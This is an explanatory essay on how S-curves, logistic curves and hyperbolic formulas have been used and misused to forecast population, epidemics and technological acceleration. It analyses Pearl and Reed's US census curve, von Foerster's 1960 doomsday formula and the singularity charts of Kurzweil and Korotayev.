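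*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) states the rule differently, with a confidence level of 95% and 40,000 fits. The accuracy also depends on the number of observations. With eleven, the calculation above gives a 90% range of about a factor of 1.6 in either direction at half the ceiling, and meeting the rule would take roughly seven times as many.

According to *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a page of excerpts from his 1992 book, the simulations also showed that errors in the growth rate and the ceiling are linked: a slower fitted rate comes with a higher fitted ceiling. Modis later added that, in his experience, fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which usually gives recent points the most weight. This leaves a good deal to the forecaster's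 judgement. Even with the correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error.

### Pearl and Reed's forecast for the United States

The rule of thumb assumes that the data come from a logistic. The best-known test of that assumption began with *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920). Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed had independently rediscovered Verhulst's curve. They reasoned that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its size and to the room left for more people. Their curve used the thirteen census counts from 1790 to 1910, passed exactly through those for 1790, 1850 and 1910, and had a ceiling of 197.27 million.

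In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared the forecast with three new censuses. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.25% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They then fitted a second curve to all the counts up to 1940. The table compares both curves with the census counts listed in *U.S. Population Data*, with all figures in millions.

| Year | Census | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
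|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |

The original logistic curve stayed within 4% of the census for 40 years beyond its last data point. An exponential extending the 1900–1910 growth rate would have given 197 million for 1950, 30% too high. But the logistic was 11% too low for 1960, and the population passed its supposed ceiling during the 1960s. By 2000 the logistic forecast was 34% too low, though still closer than the exponential, which would have given 512 million.

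The population grew by 7% in the 1930s, 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s. Yule had said that a simple logistic could not produce a rising percentage growth rate.

Refitting with three more censuses made the later forecasts worse. The slow growth of the 1930s lowered the curve's ceiling by 6.7%, to 184 million, while the rate constant rose by only 2.9%. The new curve fit the sixteen counts available in 1940 better, with a typical error of 0.9 million people, compared with 1.4 million for the old one. But its forecast for 1950 was 5% too low, while the old curve's was less than 2% too low. A logistic fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million, but it starts with 7.8 million people in 1790, about twice the actual number.

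Pearl and Reed's data nearly met the conditions of Modis's rule. The 1910 count was at 47% of the fitted ceiling, just short of half, and the curve missed most of the counts by far less than 10%. Under the rule, the true ceiling would have been between about 158 and 237 million, but the population passed 237 million in the 1980s. The rule covers random errors around a logistic, and the population had stopped following the fitted curve.

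Pearl and colleagues made the forecast conditional on there being no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the climatic, biological, economic or social conditions of growth. They declined to say which of their curves would do better in 1950. This was honest, but the condition is hard to use in advance because the curve does not show whether conditions will change. Modis sets a similar condition of "natural circumstances", by which he means the kinds of events that already occurred during the period covered by the data. He also argues in his book that when data deviate from the model of natural growth in competition, the fault lies in how the forecaster used it. If so, a failed forecast could never count against the model. The review *Application of S-Shaped Curves* notes that the logistic has remained popular despite failing in long-term forecasting.

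### The turning point of an epidemic

In an epidemic, people deliberately change the conditions of growth within days. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether anyone could forecast the peak of the first COVID-19 wave in Spain while cases were still rising. Their model divides people into those who are susceptible, confined at home, infected, or recovered or dead. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules.

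At first, infections grow at a rate β − c, where β measures transmission and c is the rate at which infected people recover or die. As confinement takes effect, the growth rate moves towards

βp/(p + q) − c.

If the growth rate falls below zero, infections peak and decline. If it falls but stays positive, infections grow more slowly but still exponentially, until the disease begins to run out of susceptible people. The curve of cases bends downwards either way, so the bend does not show that a peak is coming.

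One set of values from the study, based on its fit for Spain, shows how small a change can determine whether infections peak. With β = 0.425, c = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 per day, infections double every 1.7 days at first. The growth rate then falls by a factor of about 18, to a doubling time of 31 days, but infections still don't peak. They would peak if p, the share of confined people who go out each day, were below 0.0032, a reduction of less than half a percentage point.

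The fit to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 matched those data well but gave only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Its 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The 26% estimate applied to the earlier measures, so the peak does not show that it was wrong. Even with three weeks of data after the peak, the date at which active cases would fall below 1,000 remained uncertain by about three months.

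Castro and colleagues then removed measurement error. They generated perfect data from their own model, using the values above, and fitted the same model to the growth phase, so the test assumed that the forecaster had the right model. The range of possible futures was still wide. The fit got the direction mostly right, giving only a 3% chance of a peak where there was none, so the remaining uncertainty was mainly about how many infections there would be and when.

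Fitting an ordinary S-curve assumes that growth will stop, which rules out growth that slows but never stops. In 2020, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* used a flexible S-curve to estimate a final total of 1,760,569 cases in the United States, with the curve levelling off between 30 May and mid-October, depending on how strictly levelling off was defined. The country had reported about 20 million cases by the end of the year. The paper had warned that predictions from the early stages of an epidemic are often futile.

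### "Every exponential is really an S-curve"

No quantity can grow exponentially forever in a finite world. People often respond to a forecast of continued growth by saying that every exponential is really an S-curve, which is true in the sense that growth must eventually stop, but we can't infer from this when it will stop.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve whose ceiling is 10, 100 or 1,000 times its present size. Its growth rate today is 10%, 1% or 0.1% below its starting rate, and these slowdowns could not be distinguished with ordinary data. The quantity would reach half its ceiling after about 3, 7 or 10 of its original doubling times. If it originally doubled every two years, that would take about 6 to 20 years, and the largest ceiling is 100 times the smallest. Logistic fits to AI time horizons have the same problem as long as the slowdown is too small to measure.

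A succession of S-curves can also keep a total growing exponentially. Suppose a new technology arrives every T years and follows the same S-curve as the one before, but with a ceiling k times as high. The total then becomes k times as large every T years. With k = 10 and T = 10 years, it grows by 26% a year on average and doubles about every three years, even though each technology eventually stops growing. This requires each new technology to grow faster than the total early on.

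The vehicle speeds in the Air Force's chart followed this pattern from horses to rockets. Modis suggests that the handover is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete and the old one about 90%. An S-curve fitted only to trains could have forecast train speeds correctly but been wrong about the speed of transport overall.

Stacking also makes the S-curve harder to disprove, because with enough S-curves a forecaster can fit almost any rising series after the fact. Yule thought a population might move from one logistic to another, for instance when an agricultural country industrializes, and one could describe American growth after 1940 this way. Such a description helps with forecasting only if there is separate evidence, such as a working prototype, that a successor exists and can go further. A stack also doesn't have to continue. Modis notes that a series of small S-curves can add up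 to a large one, and top vehicle speeds did eventually level off.

### Limits known from outside the data

The S-curve argument is stronger when the ceiling comes from something other than the fit. The number of people who have ever caught a disease cannot exceed the population, and solar power cannot supply more than all the energy the world uses. Even a rough limit is useful, because a quantity that starts at N and keeps growing exponentially at rate g reaches a limit L after ln(L/N)/g years, so getting the limit wrong by a factor of 2 shifts the date by only one doubling time. In Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation, solar energy's share of world energy use was doubling about every two years. If solar could supply only half of the world's energy, the trend would have to end about two years earlier than if it could supply all of it.

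This calculation gives the date by which exponential growth must end. Growth may slow much sooner, as it did in Spain's first wave of COVID-19. According to Castro and colleagues, infections in most countries were still low in July 2020 compared with the number of susceptible people, so population size would have been a poor guide to the first peak.

Economic limits are harder to establish than physical ones. For a new product, Modis recommends fitting an S-curve to cumulative sales, since its market will eventually fill up. For a company such as Microsoft, he notes that the forecast depends dramatically on whether one fits the curve to quarterly or cumulative revenue. Unless Microsoft changes fundamentally, he favours the cumulative fit, because he thinks the company has been filling a niche. Wagenvoort (2026) notes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts have systematically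 underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. A forecaster who relies on an economic ceiling should therefore say what would stop growth at that level and check whether costs are still falling as the quantity approaches it.

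## Why did a formula that fitted 2,000 years of population data fail?

Pearl and Reed's logistic curve assumed that a population grows more slowly as it fills the available room. *Doomsday*, published in Science on 4 November 1960 by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, assumed that human population growth speeds up as the population gets larger, and its formula had no upper limit. Von Foerster, a physicist, worked with Mora and Amiot in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. The article's full title included the date on which the formula reaches infinity, Friday, 13 November 2026.

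About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. Yet the formula had matched world population estimates spanning two millennia and stayed close to the actual numbers for more than 30 years after 1960.

### A growth rate that rises with numbers

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the growth rate, defined as births minus deaths per person per year. They accepted that in most species this rate falls as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. They thought people were different because people can communicate and so form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population would act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition would protect its members better and improve their living conditions. As evidence, they mentioned the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication.

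They then assumed that the growth rate is proportional to a power of the population N:

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N(t) = K/(t* − t)^k,

and the growth rate at any time is k/(t* − t). With k = 1, this is the plain hyperbola.

The idea that larger populations could cooperate better through coalitions does not require this equation. A growth rate of cN/(N + M), where c and M are constants, also rises with every additional person. As long as N is much smaller than M, this rate is almost proportional to N, as in hyperbolic growth. But it never exceeds c, so the population ends up growing exponentially and there is no singularity date. The doomsday date comes from the original equation's further assumption that the growth rate has no upper limit.

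### The 24 estimates and the fit

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population and found 24, dated from the time of Christ to 1958. They removed any that seemed to be copies of one another, so that no single estimate would count twice. According to one of their notes, they also left 1958 out of the calculations. A least-squares fit gave

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years,
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹,
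- k = 0.990 ± 0.009.

The formula's root-mean-square deviation from the population estimates, a kind of average error, was about 7%. On a log-log plot of population against the time left until t*, the estimates lay close to a straight line.

The article slightly understates the doubling time, giving it as 0.445 times the time left. Its equation for the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k))(t* − t), and with k = 0.990 the coefficient is 0.50. The next doubling after 1960 should therefore take about 34 years, rather than the 30 given by the printed coefficient.

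The authors also ran the formula backwards. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and placed the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They presented these results as a bit of fun and explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. The results were also a sign that the formula could fail badly outside the period of the data.

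### Ahead of the curve until the 1990s

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, in billions. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) lists the years in which the population reached 3, 4, 5 and 7 billion, and Moffett (1994) gives 5.6 billion for the summer of 1994. The other counts are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Actual | Formula | Actual compared with formula |
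|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 7% above |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 14% above |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7% above |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | about equal |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 10% below |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 40% below |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 70% below |

For three decades, the formula underestimated the world's population. Science published two follow-ups in this period, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), both listed in *Papers on World Population* on Umpleby's website. Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, judges that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026).

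MacEachern says population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says it was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway between the article and doomsday. The curve and the population were so close then that the answer depends on which estimate one uses.

The formula's failure showed in growth rates before it showed in totals. Between 1960 and 1974, the population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% in the formula. Between 1974 and 1987, actual growth slowed to 1.7%, while the formula's rate rose to 2.2%. The population in 1987 was still 7% above the curve because of its faster growth before 1974, so anyone who compared only totals would have concluded that the forecast was still on course.

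The formula's accuracy up to 1994 was also weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it seems. Constant growth of 2% a year, starting from 3 billion in 1960, gives 5.9 billion for 1994, only about 5% too high. A hyperbola and an exponential can both match the population data closely when the hyperbola's singularity is still decades away. But for 2020, constant growth of 2% gives 9.8 billion, about a quarter too high, while the hyperbola gives more than three times the actual number.

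Some reports in 2026 did not make this distinction. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, which summarises an article in Ars Technica, describes the forecast as one of continued exponential growth. An exponential forecast would have been fairly accurate. The formula's growth rate at the start of 1960 was 1.48% a year, and at that fixed rate there would have been 7.5 billion people in November 2026, about 10% fewer than there were. This was partly luck, because actual growth was faster at first and slower later. Still, the formula's large error came entirely from its rising growth rate.

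### What the close fit could not show

Each year's population is the previous year's plus births and minus deaths, which are small by comparison, so the series is smooth and many different curves fit it well. The world reached 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 billion people in 1960, 1974, 1987, 2011 and 2022. A straight line fitted to these five points has an R-squared of 0.999, and an exponential fitted to the logarithms of the populations has an R-squared of 0.991. Extended to 2100, the line gives 14 billion people and the exponential gives 28 billion. Although both curves fit the past data closely, at least one of these forecasts must be wrong by a factor of about 1.4 or more.

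The same applies to the 1960 fit. According to the formula, the population had risen nearly 30-fold since the time of Christ. A typical miss of 7% is small compared with such a rise, so R-squared would have been close to 1. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still calls the result "a striking discovery" because such a simple equation fits the estimates so accurately. That accuracy is evidence only about the period the estimates cover.

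The ± 5.50 years is a standard error, so it is valid only if population really follows this formula and the 24 estimates differ from it only by independent random errors. The authors said they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, or roughly two standard errors. Even with the date moved two standard errors later, to the end of 2037, and the same K and k, the formula gives 13 billion people for 2024, when there were 8.2 billion.

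Even among formulas of this type, the date was less certain than the standard error implies. As in Johansen and Sornette's fits, a steeper curve can compensate for a later date. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 as another reasonable fit. That curve fits less well than it appears to by eye, because it has the population growing by only 49% between 1900 and 1958. The original formula gives 83%, which is close to the actual increase.

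The date t* depended mainly on the recent estimates, which came from a period when death rates were falling fast. If K and k stay the same, moving t* by ten years changes the formula's value for 1950 by 11% to 15%, but its value for the time of Christ by only 0.5%. The ancient estimates mainly helped to determine the exponent.

Those ancient estimates were few and rough. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ. An average miss of 7% over 24 points means no single miss can exceed about 34%, so the authors' estimate for that date can't have been much above 140 million. Later estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. Suppose the true number was 250 million. A curve with the same t* passing through this number and the formula's value for 1950 has an exponent of 0.70, which is more than 30 of the authors' standard errors below 0.990. A new fit to all the estimates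 would change the exponent less, but the example shows how much the stated precision depended on treating very uncertain numbers as accurate to within a few percent.

### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that if Charlemagne had known the formula, he could have used the population evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper put the margin in 1960 at about ten years and added that its forecast extrapolated only 4 percent beyond the last observation.

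The Charlemagne example resembles a hold-out test, but it assumes he already had the right type of equation, which the authors chose with 20th-century data in view. A real test would use the equation someone in the year 800 would have picked. Population had grown so slowly until then that a constant, or a very slow exponential, would have been a natural choice.

The article doesn't include the calculations behind the three margins, but a simple version shows how accurate the evidence had to be. Suppose Charlemagne knew that k was 0.990 and had two population figures, one for the time of Christ and one for 800. If both lay exactly on the curve, he would get the right t*. If the first figure were 10% too low, he would get 1755, and if it were 10% too high, 2399. To get a margin of 300 years, he would therefore need to know the population of the ancient world to within about 10%, and nobody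 knows it that accurately even now.

The margins shrink mostly because the later estimates were made closer to the predicted date. Charlemagne's 300 years were about 24% of the time remaining in 800, and Elizabeth's 110 years were about a quarter of the time remaining in her day. The figure was about 14% for Napoleon and 15% for the paper itself. All these margins are measured from 2026.87, a date that itself came from the fit, so they show how closely the formula's results agreed when it was fitted to different stretches of data. They don't show how accurately it could predict a singularity, because none occurred.

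### Why the growth rate stopped rising

The assumption about food held up better than the one about growth. Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep feeding people, as it had for over 100 generations. They rejected the fear of famine and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death". According to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (Popular Science, 2026), they were right that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

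The growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, also told Popular Science that the earlier rise happened because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease allowed more children to survive, not because families were having many more of them.

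Falling death rates can raise population growth only so far, because they cannot go below zero. According to the paper, the birth rate would have had to fall by about half for the population to stop growing. This means there were about half as many deaths as births, and the birth rate was about twice the growth rate. Since the population was growing by 1.5% to 2% a year, the birth rate was about 3% to 4%. If births had continued at that rate and nobody had died, the population would have grown by 3% to 4% a year. The formula's growth rate passes 3% in 1994 and 4% in 2002. To stay on the curve after that, people would have needed to have children at a higher rate than in 1960, even if nobody died.

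The birth rate fell by slightly more than half, according to MacEachern's analysis, reported by IBTimes UK. As children became more likely to survive, parents had fewer of them. People moved from farms to cities, where children cost more and contributed less work, and women gained access to education, paid work and contraception. Technology had raised population growth by keeping people alive, but in richer, healthier societies it came with smaller families, so the link between technology and population growth that von Foerster had relied on weakened and then reversed.

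It is less clear whether anyone could have known this in 1960. Spears says that population specialists understood at the time that falling mortality was behind the growth, and that there was never any reason to expect it to continue so fast. Cohen stresses that nobody knew the growth rate was about to peak. Both can be right, since specialists could have understood the mechanism without being able to date the turning point. They also had conflicting examples, since birth rates in Western Europe had fallen during industrialization, but the United States, one of the richest countries in the world, was having a baby boom.

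A forecaster in 1960 could have improved on the formula by treating births and deaths separately. The equation's single growth rate combined a death rate that could fall only so far with a birth rate that depended on how many children people wanted. The data showed the difference between the two rising, but the formula's close fit did not reveal that falling death rates could not keep widening it for much longer.

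### Critics and the authors' intentions

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science to object, and some called the forecast "ridiculous" or "manifestly absurd". Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, were among the critics whose letters the journal printed that March, with a reply in which the forecasters defended their calculations. The critics were right that an infinite population is impossible, but they could not tell from this when the curve would fail, and the formula remained fairly accurate for another three decades.

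In 1962 von Foerster and his co-authors published another article in Science, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The 1960 article has elements of both. Its subtitle is conditional: population will approach infinity on the given date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". In the text, however, the authors wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and that they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations.

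Von Foerster and his colleagues did not mean the exact day seriously. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Cohen as saying that it was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, though IBTimes UK cautions that the original article does not give this reason. The calculated date of 2026.87, rounded to two decimals, could fall anywhere between about 12 and 16 November, a range that includes the 13th, and the standard error was 5.5 years either way.

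In 1960, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called von Foerster "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", but the last part of the *Science* article is about how to avoid that outcome. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at whatever level people chose. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the mechanism would have to work through births. The birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 value, with families averaging slightly more than two children. The article lists some of other people's suggestions, including legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and the removal of tax deductions. It also mentions space travel, with regret that the travellers could not receive permits to return.

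Even if the article was a warning, people heeding it can't explain why its forecast failed, because its influence was far too small to change family size worldwide. The birth rate did reach the article's target, but the growth rate peaked only three years after publication, and Spears describes falling birth rates as a trend of many decades that has occurred nearly everywhere. He thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without the coercive policies of China (a one-child limit) and India (forced sterilization). The article did have readers outside science. MacEachern found citations of it in a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in an abortion case before the United States Supreme Court in 1971.

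The population has also kept growing even though the birth rate has halved, because people now live much longer and the large generations born earlier are still having children. The authors had expected longer lives to make growth harder to stop.

### New curves through the same data

The failure of the doomsday formula has not ended attempts to describe world population with a single equation. Yakovenko's 2025 study, published in the journal Physica A, keeps the hyperbola for the past but replaces the singularity with a peak. The new formula is

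N(t) = C/√((t* − t)² + w²),

where C and w are constants. Long before t*, w hardly matters and the curve is almost a hyperbola. Near t*, w keeps the denominator above zero, so the population reaches a maximum of C/w and then declines. The fit puts this maximum at slightly more than 8 billion people, close to von Foerster's doomsday.

The predicted size agrees well with the current count, but this is a weak test because the formula was fitted to population data up to almost the present. Any curve that follows recent data closely will be near 8 billion now. IBTimes UK cites the United Nations' 2024 estimate of 8.2 billion, and Popular Science gives about 8.3 billion for October 2026.

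The growth rate is a better test, since it should be close to zero at a peak. The population passed 8 billion in 2022 and has since grown by roughly 75 million a year, or 0.9%. The United Nations projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical about its peak, which the fit puts at about 2030. Taken literally, the curve therefore gives the same population for 2085 as for 1975, about 4 billion, which is roughly 6 billion below the UN projection.

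The United Nations projection could be wrong too, especially about how many children people will have decades from now. But unlike Yakovenko's formula, it follows age groups over time. Most of the adults of 2050 are already alive, and today's large young generations will have children even if each family is small, so births will exceed deaths for some time in many countries. For the population to peak within the next few years, deaths would have to catch up with births almost immediately, and current growth shows no sign of this.

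Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) applied a more general equation, borrowed from the physics of disordered materials, to population growth over the past 12,000 years. With different terms left out, it reduces to Malthus's exponential, Verhulst's logistic or von Foerster's hyperbola, so it can describe periods in which population grew in different ways. A forecaster still has to decide which kind of growth will come next.

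The outcome depends on a fitted parameter that Zaccone and Trachenko call K, which is unrelated to von Foerster's K. Zaccone told IFLScience that it "does not correspond to a single measurable quantity". It combines resources, technology, energy, pandemics, political instability and changes in fertility, among other things. Some news reports cited this work for a halving of the world's population by 2064, but Zaccone said such scenarios are not certainties. To know whether K will stay at its fitted value, one would have to forecast fertility, mortality and everything else it contains, which von Foerster's equation had also left out.

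## How does the starting point of the time axis change the apparent rate?

Von Foerster and colleagues drew their log-log plot against the time left until 2026.87, a date from their own fit. Most charts of accelerating history count back from the present instead. The starting point changes the shape of the curve on a logarithmic time axis, but not on an ordinary one, where 1,000 years take up the same width wherever the count begins. Changing it on a logarithmic axis hardly moves old events but moves recent ones a long way, and a forecast depends mostly on the recent ones.

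### Two ages for every event

Take an event in year t. Its time before present is a = t₀ − t, where t₀ is the year in which someone draws the chart or compiles the list. Its time before singularity is t* − t, where t* is a supposed singularity date. The two ages differ by d = t* − t₀, so

t* − t = a + d.

Suppose that major events happen at a rate that rises hyperbolically:

y = C/(t* − t) = C/(a + d),

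where C is a constant. On a log-log plot against time before singularity, this is a straight line with a slope of −1. Against time before present it is a curve. When a increases by 1%, a + d increases by only a/(a + d) of 1%, so the slope is

−a/(a + d).

The table gives this slope for a chart drawn in 2000.

| Years before 2000 | t* = 2000 | t* = 2029 | t* = 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
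| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.97 | −0.91 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

For events much older than d, the three columns are almost the same, so we can't use prehistoric events to tell which t* is right. The curve bends where a is close to d. On the chart for t* = 2029, the line flattens over the last century, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the rate had stopped rising.

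Changing the origin of a logarithmic time axis can move recent events a long way on the page. If each factor of ten is 2 centimetres wide, changing the origin from 2000 to 2029 moves an event from 1995 by 1.7 centimetres, but an event from the year 1000 by only a quarter of a millimetre.

A logarithmic axis also never reaches zero. After 10 years before present come 1 year, 5 weeks, 4 days and so on, at equal distances, so the present is infinitely far along the axis. If the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −1 all the way, the rate is C/a, which becomes infinite at a = 0. The singularity date is then t₀, the year the chart was drawn, and any other downward slope gives the same date. A chart drawn in 1950 with such a line therefore has its singularity in 1950.

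### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

The best-known charts of this kind are by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of history with a "historical exponential view". Three charts near the beginning plot the time from each major event to the next on a logarithmic scale. One has a linear time axis, and the other two have logarithmic axes of years before present.

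In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, the historian Andrey Korotayev (2018) reanalysed the two log-log charts but could not trace the data behind one of them. The other uses a list by Theodore Modis, the S-curve forecaster, of 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet, dated in years before 2000. The time from one milestone to the next is typically about half the earlier one's age, whether that age is a billion years or a hundred, so the points lie close to a straight line.

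Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be about a week apart. This is roughly what the axis implies, because if the gap to the next event is half the age of the last one, an event from a month ago must be followed by another within about two weeks. Drum asked why Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045 if the chart put it "right on our doorstep".

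Kevin Kelly made this a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that any log-log graph of a function will show a singularity at time zero, "that is, now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, he would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. A chart drawn when cities first appeared or when radio was invented would have led to the same conclusion.

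Kelly is right about straight lines on such an axis, but not about every function. He also describes exponential growth as straight on a log-log graph, but it is straight on a semi-log graph. If the rate of events grew exponentially by 2% a year, its slope on a log-log graph against time before present would be −0.1 five years back, −2 a hundred years back and −20 a thousand years back, so the curve would level off towards a finite value at the present.

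For a hyperbola with a fixed singularity date, the chart's shape would also depend on when it was drawn. If t* is 2029, Franklin's chart would have had a slope of −0.81 at 1,000 years before 1800 and −0.30 at 100 years. With perfect data, he could have seen from this bend that the singularity was still more than two centuries away. But with real milestones, he would have had only a few intervals from the last few thousand years, and they don't agree even to within several centuries. He could easily have drawn a straight line and dated the singularity to his own time.

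Kelly has a separate argument about ordinary charts, on which an exponential seems to shoot upwards at the end. A quantity that doubles every ten years gains half its final height in the last ten years of the chart, whatever the final year is. Philip Winston illustrated this for Kelly by extending such a curve in ten-year steps. Each time, the part that had looked vertical became nearly flat, and a new vertical part appeared at the end. This is a good reason not to read a date off the steep part of an exponential, but the argument doesn't apply to a hyperbola, whose percentage growth rate rises as t* approaches.

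### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered both critics by rejecting the extension. He told Drum by email that a log-log plot "cannot go into the future" and that the chart was only meant to show past acceleration. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, calls the extension "utterly invalid" for the reasons Kelly gave. He writes that a straight line may be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. Even then, the forecaster has to check that the technologies behind the trend will not reach a limit.

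He also denied that his singularity involves anything infinite, and compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. He gave the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, as an example of smooth but transformative growth. Its growth from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes looked the same on a logarithmic scale as its later growth from 10 million to 80 million, but only the later growth had large effects on society.

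This reply doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2045, because he derived it from trends in computing power, not from the milestone charts. But it also means that his "Countdown to Singularity" chart contains no information about when the singularity will happen. For that, Kurzweil pointed to another chart in the book, which shows how long communication technologies such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use. That chart covers different data from a much shorter period, so it can't show that billions of years of milestones lead to the same date.

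Kurzweil's rule against extending log-log plots is too broad. A log axis of years before present can't show next year, because its age would be negative, but a log axis of years before 2029 can. The doomsday plot of 1960 used an axis that counts back from a future date, so extending its line gave a real forecast, although the forecast was wrong.

### Panov's rates and Korotayev's curve

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a separate list of what he called phase transitions or biospheric revolutions. He plotted one divided by the time to the next event, which gives a rate in events per year, so an interval of 50 years becomes 0.02 a year. On a logarithmic scale, this only turns a chart of the intervals upside down, but a forecaster can compare the rate directly with the formula C/(t* − t).

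Korotayev applied Panov's transformation to Modis's list and let a least-squares fit choose t*. The result, after he rounded an exponent of 1.003 to 1, was

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

with an R-squared of 0.999. For Panov's list, he got a constant of 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and a singularity date of 2027, with an equally high R-squared.

The formula is easy to check against history in round numbers. It gives roughly one major event per century at about 200 years before 2029, one per millennium at about 2,000 years before, and one per billion years at two billion years before. As with any hyperbola, the rate doubles each time the number of years left halves.

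Korotayev objects to Kurzweil calling this acceleration exponential, and the data support Korotayev. On Modis's list, the event rate rises from one in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, or about 27 doublings. Exponential growth would have spread these doublings evenly over 10 billion years, with one every 370 million years. Instead, about 15 of them came in the last 2.2 million years. This rules out exponential growth, but it does not show that the event rate becomes infinite, or when.

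### Which events fix the singularity date?

Each interval on the list gives its own estimate of t*. Korotayev assigns the rate for an interval to the year in which the interval starts. If an interval of length I starts in year t, its rate is 1/I, and his formula gives

t* = t + 2.054 × I.

The table applies this to the last ten intervals on Modis's list.

| Milestone that starts the interval | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Singularity date |
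|---|---|---|---|
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 296 |
| Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | 8,200 | 358 BC |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 3515 |
| Wheel, writing, large civilizations | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 2032 |
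| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 2042 |

The estimates vary by thousands of years for the older intervals and by decades for the recent ones. An interval that is 20% too long shifts t* by about 20% of the time left until the singularity. This shift is six or seven thousand years for rock art and about 15 years for the transistor. So although the curve covers 10 billion years, a few intervals since about 1450 determine its singularity date.

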